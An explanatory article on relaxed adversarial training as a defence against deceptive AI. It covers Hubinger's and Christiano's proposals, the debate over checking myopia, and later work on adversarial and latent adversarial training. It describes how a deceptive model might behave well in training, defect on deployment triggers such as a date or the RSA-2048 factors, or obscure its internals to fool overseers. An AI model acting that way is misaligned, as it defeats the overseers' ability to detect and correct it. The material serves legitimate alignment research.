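# Relaxed adversarial training and the two kinds of competitiveness: Evan Hubinger's alignment proposals of 2019 and 2020

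## What problem was relaxed adversarial training meant to solve?

Relaxed adversarial training is a proposed method for training an AI model never to behave unacceptably, even in situations that its developers cannot reproduce during training. It extends adversarial training, in which a second system, the adversary, searches for inputs that make the model fail so that developers can train those failures away. In the relaxed version, the adversary can describe a possible situation instead of producing an actual input, and an overseer judges whether the model would misbehave in it. The method belongs to AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue what people intend.

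Relaxed adversarial training began as Paul Christiano's idea. Evan Hubinger developed it into a formal scheme while doing research at OpenAI, with Christiano as mentor, and published it in September 2019 as *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*. Hubinger wrote *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* as a research fellow at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It is dated 29 May 2020, and a version appeared on the preprint server arXiv that December. Five of the eleven proposals include relaxed adversarial training. The overview also splits the question of whether a proposal is competitive into two, one about training and one about the finished system. Both texts are conceptual discussions of systems more capable than any that existed at the time, and neither reports an experiment on a trained model.

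### Good behaviour in training, disaster afterwards

Developers train a neural network by giving it inputs, scoring its outputs with a loss function, and adjusting the network's parameters to lower the score, usually by gradient descent. The loss function gives worse outputs higher scores. Developers can measure performance only on the inputs they have. Hubinger starts with a model that does well on all of those inputs but behaves disastrously on some other input after deployment.

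In most software, a failure like this is a nuisance that somebody can fix. By 2018, Christiano was worried that a powerful system might do irreversible damage in a single failure, before anybody could correct it. Good average performance would then not be enough. He counted the difficulty of ensuring good behaviour in the worst case among the most likely reasons that aligning systems built with existing machine-learning methods might prove impossible.

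*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which appeared three months before the scheme, gave one reason a well-trained model might have such an input. A trained network may itself run a search, comparing possible actions and choosing those that score high on some objective represented inside it. That objective is found by training rather than written by programmers, and training keeps it because it happened to give good results on the training inputs. Things can therefore go wrong in two places. Outer alignment is the question of whether a model that pursued its training objective would be one its developers want, and inner alignment is the question of whether the model that training produces actually pursues the training objective.

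Their toy example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes, earning a reward of 1 for reaching a door and 0 otherwise. Every door in training is red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may head for the red objects. This is worse than incompetence, because the agent still navigates well and so works efficiently towards the wrong objective.

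The maze agent does not hide its aim, and a few blue doors in the training set would probably expose it. A deceptive model is a harder case. It has learned enough about the training process to work out what is rewarded, and it behaves that way so that gradient descent does not change its aim, which is different and which it expects to be able to act on later. More tests may not help, since the model can do well on any test it recognises as one.

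### What counts as acceptable

Developers cannot demand that a model never make a mistake, so the scheme needs a lower standard that a model could always meet. Hubinger takes this standard, called acceptability, from Christiano. As Hubinger quotes him, Christiano defines it by two conditions: developers can be content if the model always behaves acceptably and earns a high reward on average, and requiring acceptable behaviour at all times "wouldn't make a hard problem too much harder".

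A bookkeeper's occasional typing error is acceptable in Christiano's sense, because an employer can live with such errors if they are rare enough. Stealing the firm's money is unacceptable, however good the bookkeeper's other work is. A rule against ever mistyping a figure would fail the second condition, since hardly any bookkeeper could keep it. A rule that forbade only rudeness to customers would be easy to keep, but it would fail the first condition, because a polite thief would satisfy it.

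A model that makes an honest mistake is therefore still acceptable, and so is one that does nothing of interest. Acceptability is a minimum requirement, and the ordinary reward has to make the model useful. Hubinger suggests that the requirement might be corrigibility (letting people correct the system or shut it down), the absence of deception, or myopia (choosing each output by a fixed standard and not by its later consequences). Rohin Shah's *AI alignment 2018 2019 review* similarly argues that robustness to every possible mistake seems too much to ask of an AI agent, since humans don't have it either, whereas corrigibility seems comparatively easy to verify because it does not seem to depend on the domain in which the agent works.

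Christiano had earlier distinguished benign failures from malign ones, in which a system applies its intelligence to something actively bad, and conceded that some cases fall between them. Suppose a system predicts what a person wants and then searches through all possible strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction. A small error in the prediction is benign in itself, but a powerful search will find strategies that exploit it, and the result may be as harmful as a malign failure. Christiano hoped that aiming for corrigible behaviour rather than the best possible behaviour would sharpen the distinction, but called that hope highly speculative. This matters because the second condition holds only if a model can tell acceptable from unacceptable actions fairly easily.

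### Why a term in the loss is not enough

What Hubinger wants is a general conversion: take any training procedure, however capable the models it produces, and turn it into one that costs little more to run, produces models just as capable, and guarantees acceptability as well. The obvious first attempt is to make unacceptable behaviour expensive in the loss function. For a model M and an input x, the quantity that training brings down would look roughly like this, where k sets the price of an unacceptable act:

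average over training inputs x of [ task error of M on x + k × (1 if M acts unacceptably on x, otherwise 0) ]

Hubinger expects something like this to be part of almost any safe system. The trouble is that the loss is an average. If k is 1,000 and the model acts unacceptably on one training input in a million, the failure adds only 0.001 to the loss, which may have little effect on training. If the model acts unacceptably only on inputs that never occur in training, the failure adds nothing. A low loss therefore supports a guarantee only about the average case, and only while the inputs in deployment resemble those in training.

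Inner alignment is a further problem. Changing the loss changes what training selects for, but the model may still learn an objective that just happens to match the new loss on the training inputs, as "something red" matched "a door". Hubinger cites a technical report by Pedro Ortega and colleagues at DeepMind, who reached a related concern through a different argument. They wrote that a system of limited capacity can start to learn how to learn without anybody having designed it to, and that its designers cannot easily control what it learns. If a model is deceptive, a penalty on unacceptable behaviour gives it one more requirement to meet until training ends.

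Some of these objections are better established than others. Training works by averaging a loss over samples, and that loss doesn't measure how the model behaves on other inputs. In 2019, the claim that a model would acquire its own objective and conceal it rested on theoretical argument. Hubinger and colleagues wrote that some learned systems may never run an internal search, and that the link between such a search and a coherent objective was an assumption that needed further study. But the averaging problem alone is reason enough to want a guarantee about rare inputs, even for someone who doubts that models would become deceptive.

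### The adversary and what it cannot build

Adversarial training optimises for something closer to a model's worst case than its average case. An adversary looks for the input on which the model does worst, training corrects the model on that input, and the search repeats. Researchers had developed the technique largely on image classifiers, where an adversary can often cause an error by changing an image's pixels very slightly. When the technique is applied to acceptability, the hope is that if a good adversary can no longer find an input that produces unacceptable behaviour, no such input exists.

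That inference is weak if the adversary is weak. Christiano illustrated how quickly this can happen by supposing that the adversary needs 2<sup>N</sup> seconds to find the Nth failure. It would then reach failure 16 after a day of searching and only failure 24 after a year. The world is far more complex than any training procedure, so it will sooner or later produce failures that the adversary can't find.

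Other inputs are unavailable because nobody can produce them yet, such as genuine news reports of a future financial crisis. An adversary could invent such reports, but a capable model might detect that they were fake, and its good behaviour on them would then be little evidence of how it would behave on real ones. A deceptive model could even behave well until it received an input containing the answer to a computation that no one can currently carry out.

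Christiano's remedy was to make the adversary's task easier by having it describe a condition, "the input contains genuine reports of a financial crisis", instead of producing the reports. Hubinger calls such a description a pseudo-input. Any real input either meets the description or fails it, so one pseudo-input can cover an enormous number of inputs, most of which nobody will ever see.

Christiano compared the move to formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to establish that a system never breaks a stated rule. For the adversary, verification widens the range of permitted attacks. An adversary with a wider range is more likely to find a weakness if one exists, so its failure to find one is stronger evidence that there is none. The drawback is that the model has to withstand attacks that may not correspond to any real input.

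Hubinger quotes two requirements from Christiano for making this relaxation reasonable. It must be easy enough for the model to avoid unacceptable behaviour on every pseudo-input. It must also be easy for the adversary to find a pseudo-input on which the model behaves unacceptably, if one exists. Looser rules for what counts as a pseudo-input make the adversary's task easier and the model's harder. Stricter rules do the opposite, and if they allow only concrete inputs, the method becomes ordinary adversarial training.

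For this reason Christiano's framework allows "an input that contains X" but excludes a description such as "inputs that would make the agent want to kill everyone". The excluded description already assumes the failure, so every model would be judged to behave badly on those inputs, including a perfectly safe model for which no such inputs exist. Training could never reduce that penalty.

### Who does the judging

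The relaxation removes the need to construct inputs, but a developer can't run a model on a description and look at the output. Somebody has to predict what the model would do if the description came true, which takes both an understanding of the model's internals and the judgement to recognise unacceptable behaviour.

Christiano thought the approach was much more likely to succeed if the overseer was considerably smarter than the model being trained. He suspected that researchers had been so pessimistic about reliability partly because they pictured a human trying to supervise a much smarter model. He proposed using amplification to produce smarter overseers. In Hubinger's notation, Amp(M) is the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to the model M. For example, to check whether a long contract contains a harmful clause, H might ask M about one clause at a time and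 then combine the answers. H and M should be able to do more together than either could alone, and H still decides the final answer.

Amplification can also supply the main training task. In imitative amplification, developers train M to imitate Amp(M). As M improves, H has a better assistant, so Amp(M) improves too. The ideal end point is what Christiano calls HCH, for "Humans Consulting HCH", a vast tree of humans who answer questions by consulting other humans, who do the same. Actual training can only approach HCH because, as Hubinger notes, the limit assumes infinite data, an infinitely large model and infinite training time. This setup is useful for relaxed adversarial training because the overseer becomes more capable as the model does.

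With Amp(M) in both roles, as adversary and as judge, the starting version of the scheme takes three steps. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* presents it as a formal rendering of Christiano's proposal:

1. The adversary, Adv(M), puts a question to Amp(M): on what pseudo-input is M especially likely to recommend an unacceptable action? The answer is a description, α.
2. The acceptability predicate, C(M, α), puts another question to Amp(M): is M unacceptable on α? The value is 1 for yes and 0 for no, so that C marks failures.
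3. The penalty on the model is the verdict on the adversary's own suggestion, L<sub>M</sub> = C(M, Adv(M)).

M might, for example, manage payments for a bank. In the first step H, with M's help, might propose the description "an input showing that the bank's auditors have lost access to the records". In the second, H examines M, also with M's help, to judge whether it would start misdirecting money on such an input. H would need transparency tools for this, which are methods for working out what a model represents and computes by examining its internals. If the verdict is 1, training changes M to lower the penalty as well as to do its ordinary task, and the adversary looks for another description. Nobody has to construct an actual input that fits the description.

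M takes part in every one of these steps, including judging its own conduct, so a misaligned M could corrupt the verdict. The yes-or-no verdict also gives the same penalty of 1 to a situation that will probably arise next week and to one that will almost certainly never arise, and it depends on somebody ruling out the unfair descriptions beforehand. Hubinger therefore treats this version as a first draft and replaces the verdict with an estimate of how likely M is to behave unacceptably in deployment.

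## How does the scheme work, and what must be true for it to succeed?

### From a verdict to a probability

The revised penalty is an estimate of the probability that M will behave unacceptably on an input x that it meets in deployment. Nobody can calculate that probability directly, because nobody has the deployment inputs. But the probability of a failure that fits a given pseudo-input α is a product of two factors:

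P(x fits α) × P(M acts unacceptably on x, given that x fits α)

The adversary's task is to find the description that makes this product as large as possible. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* then takes the product for that description as the penalty on the model:

L<sub>M</sub> = P<sub>M</sub>(x fits Adv(M)) × P<sub>M</sub>(M acts unacceptably on x, given that x fits Adv(M))

P<sub>M</sub> stands for an estimate by Amp(M), so the human H makes both estimates with M's help. Some of the statements are logical, and logical statements don't always have well-defined probabilities. Hubinger therefore suggests asking H for the break-even price of a contract that pays $1 if A and B are both true and refunds the buyer if B is false. A price of 30 cents means a 30% probability of A given B.

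In the bank example, suppose H expects one deployment input in a hundred to show that the auditors have lost access to the records, and thinks that M would misdirect money on half of those inputs. The penalty is 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.005. Another description might fit only one input in a million but make misconduct certain, which gives a penalty of 0.000001 × 1 = 0.000001. The first penalty is 5,000 times as large as the second. The formula treats all unacceptable acts as equally bad. Hubinger notes that developers could fix this by using an expected cost instead of a probability. A rare catastrophe might then outweigh a common theft.

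The weighting also makes it less important to ban unfair descriptions. A description such as "inputs that would make M want to kill everyone" is harmless to a safe model, because H should estimate that almost no deployment input fits it, which makes the first factor close to zero.

### What the adversary is still for

The product cannot exceed the true probability of failure, because it leaves out every failure that doesn't fit the description. If M fails in ten unrelated situations, each with a probability of 0.001, a description of one of them gives 0.001 when the total is 0.01. Hubinger's seventh footnote claimed that the approximation is exact only if some description fits all the unacceptable cases and nothing else. A reader of the post pointed out that this is too strict. The approximation is exact whenever the best description covers every unacceptable case, even if it also covers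 acceptable ones. The description "any input" therefore also makes it exact, because the first factor is 1 and the second is the whole probability of failure.

Hubinger keeps the adversary for two reasons, even though H could estimate without it how likely M is to misbehave in deployment. First, a narrow description gives H something definite to check, and developers can restrict the adversary to the kinds of description that are easiest to check. Second, developers can train the adversary separately, rewarding it for descriptions that raise H's estimate of failure.

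The adversary could be a different system from M, but developers would then need a guarantee that it was acceptable too. Hubinger suggests giving the adversary a task so narrow that it could hardly learn deception from its data, such as proving theorems of the form "if α is true, there is an input on which M fails".

Another reader thought the penalty was circular. The deployment inputs depend partly on which model the developers deploy, which depends on what the adversary proposed during training. If proposing a situation leads training to remove a failure, that situation may become less likely in deployment. The adversary then stops proposing it, and training stops working against the failure, so the process might never settle. One remedy the reader suggested was to have H estimate what would happen if training stopped now and the developers deployed the current M, so that the estimate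 doesn't depend on later training.

### Failures at random

The simplest kind of unacceptable model fails at random, but too rarely for training to reveal it. Suppose M behaves acceptably on all n training steps and then takes m steps in deployment. Assume that the steps are independent and that training and deployment inputs have the same distribution. Let p be the unknown chance that M behaves acceptably on any one step, with every value from 0 to 1 equally likely beforehand.

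After n acceptable steps, Bayes' rule gives p the probability density (n + 1)p<sup>n</sup>. The chance that M also behaves acceptably on all m deployment steps is the average of p<sup>m</sup> under that density:

∫<sub>0</sub><sup>1</sup> (n + 1) p<sup>n</sup> p<sup>m</sup> dp = (n + 1)/(m + n + 1)

The chance of at least one failure in deployment is 1 minus this, or m/(m + n + 1). This is about 0.1% with a million training steps and a thousand deployment steps, and about 50% with equal numbers of each. A system that takes a thousand times as many steps in deployment as in training will almost certainly fail at least once.

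Hubinger considers the uniform prior conservative and hopes that unacceptable behaviour is rarer than it implies. Continuing to train the model during deployment does not by itself improve the odds, because the n steps differ from the m steps in whether people can recover from a failure. Continued training might help if it meant one failure was no longer enough to cause irreversible harm.

Suppose the chance of at least one failure is e, and the harm becomes irreversible only after d failures. Hubinger estimated numerically that the risk of irreversible harm falls to roughly e<sup>d</sup>, or to e<sup>d</sup>/m<sup>d−1</sup> if the failures must be consecutive. With e at 0.001 and m at 1,000, the risk is about one in a million if two failures are needed, and about one in a billion if they must be consecutive. Hubinger's more precise fit multiplies the last figure by four, which changes little.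 Whether the failures are independent matters much more, because if a single flaw makes M fail on a whole class of inputs, the second failure may come soon after the first.

A deceptive model that cannot tell training from deployment might also fail at random, but on purpose. Suppose it gains 1 if it behaves acceptably throughout training and then misbehaves at least once in deployment, and 0 otherwise. It would choose p to maximise

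p<sup>n</sup>(1 − p<sup>m</sup>)

Setting the derivative to zero gives p<sup>m</sup> = n/(m + n), so a model that gets through training misbehaves in deployment with probability m/(m + n). A model that fails by accident carries almost the same risk. If the overseer notices every misstep, training would also expose most deceptive models. With n at a million and m at a thousand, a deceptive model's best strategy fails before deployment about 63% of the time. But such a model might misbehave only on the inputs where it does most damage, and an average over all inputs would then understate the danger.

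### Failures on cue

These calculations hold only if training and deployment are indistinguishable, and a deceptive model would look for differences it could use as a trigger for misbehaving. Christiano's example is the factorisation of RSA-2048, a number published as a challenge to find its two large prime factors, which nobody has done. A model can check proposed factors by multiplying them, but an adversary would have to find the factors to build the input. Developers could therefore train the model against concrete inputs for years without triggering the failure, which could then occur in deployment if somebody published the factors.

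No one had publicly factored RSA-2048 by 1 December 2026, according to *Is RSA broken?* (2026), a website that monitors the question and gave the public factoring record as 896 bits. In *RSA-896*, Weis (2026) reports setting that record on 19 September with Anthropic's AI model Claude. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) announced in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The statement names no algorithm and describes no immediate threat to the public.

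Other triggers are easier to imagine. A model trained on a lot of web text could use the date, behaving well until it reads an input from 2030. Hubinger's third example was an input containing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. RSA-2048 certainly has factors, so an adversary can at least prove that the triggering input exists, but in 2019 nobody knew whether the Riemann hypothesis had a proof. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude in November 2026, as *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reported. A developer can now put the proof into a test input. A model with that trigger deployed before the proof was found would have passed every test and then encountered the proof in use.

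Under the weighted penalty, H has to judge how likely the trigger is to occur and what M would do if it did, but the adversary doesn't have to prove that a triggering input exists.

Hubinger describes three more hard cases:

- **Meta-learning.** M may itself run a search or learning process, and the policy that comes out of it may be unacceptable even if M's own objective is aligned. A deceptive M could also run the search in a way that favours policies sharing its aim.
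- **Suboptimality alignment.** M may behave well only because of a defect or an error in its reasoning. With more information or more time to think, it might become deceptive, so the overseer has to judge what M could turn into as well as what it is now.
- **Acceptability modelling.** M may contain its own version of the acceptability predicate. The overseer then has to find any differences between the two versions, and M might be using its own to predict which misdeeds the overseer would miss. Records of how M acquired it would help.

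A reader later questioned whether the adversary's job is feasible, since the adversary has to propose a dangerous situation from nothing, while the model only has to recognise one when it arrives, and proposing is usually much harder than checking. But a model that plans to misbehave when it sees the factors of RSA-2048 must already represent that trigger internally, so with good enough transparency tools, the adversary could read the plan instead of guessing it. This reply doesn't work for a model that has no such plan yet and would form one only in the new situation. Hubinger pointed to suboptimality alignment as the category for such models, and the reader was left asking whether it covers all of them.

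### Can a model help to oversee itself?

The recursion problem, as Hubinger calls it, is the danger that a misaligned M will corrupt Amp(M). Even if Amp(M) is entirely trustworthy, it must still be able to turn an unacceptable M into an acceptable one, which he calls the oversight problem.

For the recursion problem, Hubinger relies on keeping humans involved, at least early on, and on Amp(M) having to withstand only the models that training could actually reach, rather than every possible M. Developers could therefore have an older model, which they already trust, assist H. Let M<sub>i</sub> be that model, and let r be the smallest number of further training steps after which a new model could deceive Amp(M<sub>i</sub>). Just before that point, at step i + r − 1, Amp(M<sub>i</sub>) searches the versions saved since step i for the first unacceptable one. Developers then retrain from the version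 before it in a way that avoids the fault.

The search can be quick because each inspection of the middle version rules out about half of the remaining versions. If r is 1,000, about ten inspections are enough for the 999 saved versions, provided that a fault persists once it has appeared. Knowing r is harder. A model may become unacceptable well before it can hide the fact, and the repair depends on inspecting it during that interval. If developers overestimate r, the older overseer may approve a model that can already fool it.

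The oversight problem breaks down into four conditions, where ε is the highest risk of unacceptable behaviour that developers will accept:

1. If Amp(M) estimates the risk at less than ε, the true risk is less than ε.
2. If a model's true risk is greater than ε, some description exists that would convince Amp(M) of it.
3. The adversary can find such a description without too much difficulty.
4. There is a model, not too hard to find, for which Amp(M) is confident that the risk is less than ε.

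Amp(M) can make reliable estimates only if it has a clear idea of what counts as unacceptable and a reasonably accurate picture of the inputs M will meet in deployment. That picture could be dangerous, because knowing how deployment differs from training also helps M choose when to misbehave. Amp(M) must also judge what M would do on inputs that nobody can sample, such as one containing the factors of RSA-2048. Hubinger argues that this may be manageable because a condition that M doesn't know about and cannot test should not affect its behaviour. Only conditions that M can recognise would then matter, and Amp(M) should know about those because it includes M. This last step is a strong assumption, since H can consult M and still not learn everything M knows.

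Exposing a bad model doesn't require Amp(M) to be sure that the model is bad. Amp(M) starts out highly uncertain and should remain so unless it can see enough of M's workings to know that it would have noticed a problem. An opaque model therefore fails by default, because the adversary only needs to describe a moderately plausible failure that the readable parts don't rule out.

The same default makes it hard for a good model to pass. The model must be acceptable and readable enough for Amp(M) to be confident that it is, without being much harder to train or less capable than a model developers could otherwise have built. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. He thinks the scheme is unlikely to work unless some transparency method can meet it, and that most of the rest should follow if one does.

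### Making a model readable

Hubinger concludes that Amp(M) must know more about M than M does. It would help to know what facts M uses, which of them most affect its decisions, what it would do in situations that nobody can construct, and what objective it pursues, if any. He distinguishes three ways to get this knowledge. Developers can use tools to examine a trained model (transparency by inspection), reward the model for being easy to read (transparency by training), or give the network a structure that makes its parts easier to interpret (transparency by architecture). Hubinger expects to need some combination of the three, and they would have to work on large models.

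In one of his two sketches of a full scheme, Hubinger assumes that the most capable models will be coherent optimisers, with a world model, a procedure for searching through options and an objective that ranks them. Developers would build the network with a separate part for each. They would check, for instance, that no knowledge of the world had ended up outside the world model, and training would reward the network for keeping the parts readable. Amp(M) could then read the objective directly and check that it was aligned. The other parts would only have to be value-neutral, meaning that they did not favour some objectives over others.

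In a comment on the post, Rohin Shah guessed that many ways of thinking intelligently don't divide easily into a world model, a search and an objective. He thought the division was fine for conceptual insight but worried about using it as a plan. He couldn't say clearly what bothered him, but the objection matters because reading one part of a network proves little if the objective is spread across all the parts.

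Hubinger's other sketch applies if capable models don't need to be coherent optimisers. Developers would train a model only to predict, with no objective of its own, and inspect it to confirm that it had not learned a search procedure. A human would then make the decisions, using transparency tools to consult the model's knowledge. Hubinger doubts whether this approach could compete with others.

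A reader questioned whether a purely predictive model is possible in complicated domains. To predict Apple's share price on the day of an iPhone launch, a very accurate model might have to work out whether Apple's engineers had solved some technical problem, and the obvious way to do that is to search for a solution. Another reader replied that a model might use search and still be passive towards the world. If so, the overseer can't tell whether a model is dangerous just by finding a search procedure in it, and has to work out what the search is for.

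Reading only the world model might still be useful, even in a system that also has an objective. If Amp(M) could read M's beliefs about how deployment differs from training, developers could use M only in situations that M cannot tell apart from training. The training and deployment distributions would then match, as the calculations for random failure require, but developers would still have to keep the number of deployment steps small relative to training steps.

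## Can a model be trained on its overseer's verdict without learning to hide?

### Trained to pass the test

Training can lower the weighted penalty either by making M safer or by making M look safer to Amp(M). A commenter on *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* raised this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people aim at it. Suppose a training procedure would otherwise produce a misaligned model, and developers add the acceptability predicate to the loss. If the resulting model is still unacceptable, training has selected it for seeming acceptable, and its faults are harder to find than if the developers had left the predicate out. In the bank example, the penalty would fall whether M gave up the plan to misdirect payments or came to represent the plan in a form that H's transparency tools miss.

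Hubinger agreed that this was one of the main concerns, but replied that the predicate only has to work until the model becomes deceptive. Before that point M isn't trying to fool anybody, so the danger is ordinary overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of a training signal instead of what the signal was supposed to measure. Hubinger thought this was solvable and hoped to solve it by having the overseer enforce an easily verified condition that rules out deception, such as myopia. A deceptive model behaves well now so that it can do something else later, which a myopic model would never do. A model therefore has to stop being myopic before it can become deceptive, and an overseer that notices the loss of myopia can prevent the deception.

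In another exchange, Hubinger conceded that developers would be unlikely to catch a model that was already plotting against their transparency tools. The other participant thought this too pessimistic unless the model was much smarter than its overseer, since developers could train the overseer to detect deception. But that training would need examples already known to be deceptive.

Developers usually detect overfitting by checking whether the model does much worse on data held out of training. If the training signal is an overseer's verdict, the equivalent is an inspection whose result never enters the loss. Hubinger's 2020 overview of eleven proposals includes a scheme that works this way.

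### Inspecting a model or training it to pass

The overview combines imitative amplification with two safeguards. Under intermittent oversight, Amp(M) inspects M for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour whenever developers update the model that M is learning to imitate, but they don't train M on the verdict. Under relaxed adversarial training, they train M both to imitate Amp(M) and to lower Amp(M)'s estimate of the risk of catastrophe.

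Intermittent oversight may come too late, because M could become deceptive between two inspections and obscure its own workings before the second. Relaxed adversarial training could push M away from deception throughout training, so that there would be none to detect afterwards. But as the commenter described and the overview accepts, training might produce obfuscated models that pass oversight without meeting the condition. The two approaches should have the same ideal end point given unlimited training data, but could produce quite different models with a finite amount.

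Even a strong overseer may miss faults that a model hides. Amp(M) should be at least as capable as any model M has learned to imitate, but M may become more capable than those models by finding a more compact way to do what they do. It may also be easier to hide a fault than to find one.

The main training task also affects how likely M is to hide things. In approval-based amplification, another of the eleven proposals, M learns to maximise Amp(M)'s approval instead of imitating its answers. This rewards M directly for fooling H, so Hubinger notes that M might be more likely to hide facts or obscure its internals during oversight. But M might also learn to give H more useful information, which would make Amp(M) a better overseer.

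Developers could train on some checks and hold others back, which would expose overfitting if the two sets missed different problems. In the 2019 post, Hubinger considered a related safeguard, training several models and acting only when they all agree. One acceptable model could then block an unacceptable action. If each of three models had a 10% chance of being unacceptable, and those chances were independent, the chance that all three were unacceptable would be 0.1%. Hubinger warned that independence might be hard to achieve. It would be especially hard if one overseer had trained all three, since they could all learn to exploit the same gap in its judgement.

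### Is myopia easy to check?

Hubinger's reply needs a condition that an overseer can verify more easily than it can verify the absence of deception. In July 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo argued against relying on myopic training, in which a supervisor scores each action immediately and the agent receives no credit for later results. To train a useful agent this way, the supervisor has to build a prediction of long-term results into the score. Ngo showed that any such score is equivalent to an ordinary long-term reward. Let A(s, a) be the supervisor's approval of action a in situation s, let s′ be the next situation, and let γ be the weight the agent gives to the next step. The equivalent reward is

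R(s, a, s′) = A(s, a) − γ × max<sub>a′</sub> A(s′, a′)

Suppose the supervisor gives an action 10 points and would also give the best next action 10. If γ is 0.9, the reward is 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1. An agent that maximises the long-term sum of these rewards ranks actions exactly as the supervisor does. Planning far ahead can therefore help an agent score well under either kind of training, and myopic training doesn't by itself produce a model that thinks myopically.

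Ngo also doubted that immediate scores would prevent manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time, so that no single paragraph is long enough to manipulate the supervisor. To judge whether the first paragraph will lead to a bestseller, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book. If the agent plans to fill the book with propaganda in favour of AI, an accurate prediction will contain the propaganda, which may persuade the supervisor to approve the first paragraph. A vaguer prediction would avoid this, but Ngo thought it would lack the detail needed to train the agent to carry out complicated plans.

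Rohin Shah agreed that myopic training need not produce myopic thinking, but defended it on other grounds. A small error in a long-term reward can make a catastrophe the highest-scoring outcome, whereas a small error in approval usually can't, because a person watching the agent would disapprove of the steps towards the catastrophe. His example was a boat-racing agent that went round in circles because its automatic reward favoured it. A human asked to approve each move would have stopped the agent. Ngo replied that if the supervisor approves actions for their expected results, approval leads to the same dangerous plans as reward. Shah's defence is more convincing when the supervisor understands more than the agent, which amplification is supposed to ensure.

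Hubinger objected that Ngo's argument about manipulation doesn't apply to imitative amplification, where M's answer is scored only by how close it is to the one Amp(M) would have given, not by its expected results. Training therefore favors a manipulative answer only if Amp(M) would have given it too. A participant then asked why training would select a model that thinks "I will answer as HCH would" over one that has adopted HCH's goals. The two might give the same answers throughout training. Shah said that he, Ngo and a third participant agreed that myopic thinking would be valuable, but did not expect myopic training to produce it.

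Relaxed adversarial training can survive this criticism because its overseer is supposed to look inside the model for myopia rather than assume that training has produced it. But Ngo also pointed out that nobody had specified in much detail what myopic thinking is. The check may also be difficult, because M has to represent people's plans in order to imitate humans who plan ahead. An overseer that finds a long-term plan inside M must therefore work out whether M is predicting the plan or pursuing it. Myopia may still be easier to check than the absence of deception, but in 2020 this was a hope, and nobody had worked out a test.

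### What the other objections add

Several other objections to the 2019 post also concern this check. When Shah questioned dividing a model into three parts, Hubinger replied that the division was a minor part of the post. Shah called that a fair point and withdrew the comment from his newsletter, but the exchange didn't settle whether his doubt was justified. If it is, an overseer may also struggle to tell how far ahead a model's goals extend.

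Two further problems were that proposing a dangerous situation is harder than recognising one, and that the penalty depends on the model's deployment, which training itself changes. The commenter who raised the second problem reported that Hubinger had come to prefer a version without pseudo-inputs, in which the overseer directly inspects a property of the model, such as myopia. That version avoids both problems because nobody has to propose dangerous situations or predict deployment inputs, but the whole scheme then depends on the overseer being able to check the property.

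A commenter also worried that the scheme requires humans to settle their value judgements before deployment, including judgements about future worlds they may not understand. The suggested remedy was to count behaviour as acceptable only if it stays responsive to later feedback. The overseer would then have less to foresee, but would still have to verify that the model would keep accepting correction.

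### Adversarial training with real inputs

In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (2022), Ziegler, Nix and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how far ordinary adversarial training could go. They used a language model to continue short stories and counted any continuation that injured a character as a catastrophe. They trained a separate classifier to block such continuations. Contractors then attacked the classifier by writing injurious passages that it scored as safe, and the researchers added these to its training data. The researchers also used GPT-3 to paraphrase successful attacks, and gave the contractors a tool that highlighted the words that most influenced the classifier's injury score and suggested replacements that would lower it.

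Contractors without the tool took an average of 20 minutes to find a failure in the original classifier and 44 minutes in the final one. With the tool, the averages were 13 and 26 minutes. The 44-minute average is uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 31 to 67 minutes, and Ziegler and colleagues describe the unaided time as tripling in the abstract of the conference version. Each classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious passages in ordinary testing, so only the attacks revealed a difference between them, as one would expect from the 2019 scheme.

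The study also bears on Christiano's second condition for acceptability, that the requirement should not make the task much harder. The researchers could make the classifier so cautious that it rejected about a quarter of harmless passages, and human raters still found the filtered stories almost as good as the unfiltered ones. The tool used information from inside the classifier, and its success fits Hubinger's view that an adversary does better when it can see how a model works. But the contractors still wrote every input themselves, and people could easily recognise an injury. The classifier also had no hidden aim, so the experiment didn't test pseudo-inputs or deception.

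### Attacking the model's internal state

Latent adversarial training, which Adam Jermyn proposed in 2022 as a form of relaxed adversarial training, relaxes the adversary's task in a way that developers can implement. The adversary changes the model's activations, the numbers that a network computes between input and output, instead of the input. If a model misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048, the adversary can trigger the misbehavior without knowing the factors by finding the change in activations that they would cause.

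Jermyn noted that the adversary needs limits, because one that could change the final layers freely could make any model output anything. Christiano faced the same difficulty in deciding which pseudo-inputs to allow. Jermyn also thought the method had to start early in training, since a model that was already deceptive might have made its switch too hard to find.

Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, who thank Christiano, Hubinger and Jermyn for their posts, tested the idea on several networks. Let f be the part of the network before the chosen layer and g the part after it. For an input x with correct output y, the adversary chooses a change δ in the activations to make the loss as large as possible, and training adjusts the network to make that worst loss small:

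min over the network's parameters of Σ max<sub>δ</sub> Loss(g(f(x) + δ), y), with the size of δ at most ε

Some of the adversary's changes produce internal states that no real input could cause, so the model may fail the test in states it would never enter in use. But changing internal states directly also lets the adversary reach failures whose triggers nobody has found.

The researchers planted trojans, hidden responses to particular triggers, and then trained the models further on data without the triggers. On an image classifier, they measured the trade-off each method made between accuracy on clean images and resistance to attack. Latent training improved this trade-off by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training, both on 18 kinds of attack withheld from training and on trojans triggered by a small patch in the image. The advantage was only 1.5% on trojans triggered by natural features,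 such as an object in the picture, and about 1% on a text classifier trained with Redwood's injury data. On the chat model Llama-2-7b, latent training removed trojans better with one dataset and worse with another.

These results support the assumption that an adversary can sometimes remove a failure without producing its trigger. They don't test the overseer, because the penalty was the ordinary loss on known correct answers, not a judgement of the model's internals. The largest model had seven billion parameters, and the results depended heavily on which layer the adversary attacked. In some settings, further training, including latent training, entrenched a trojan.

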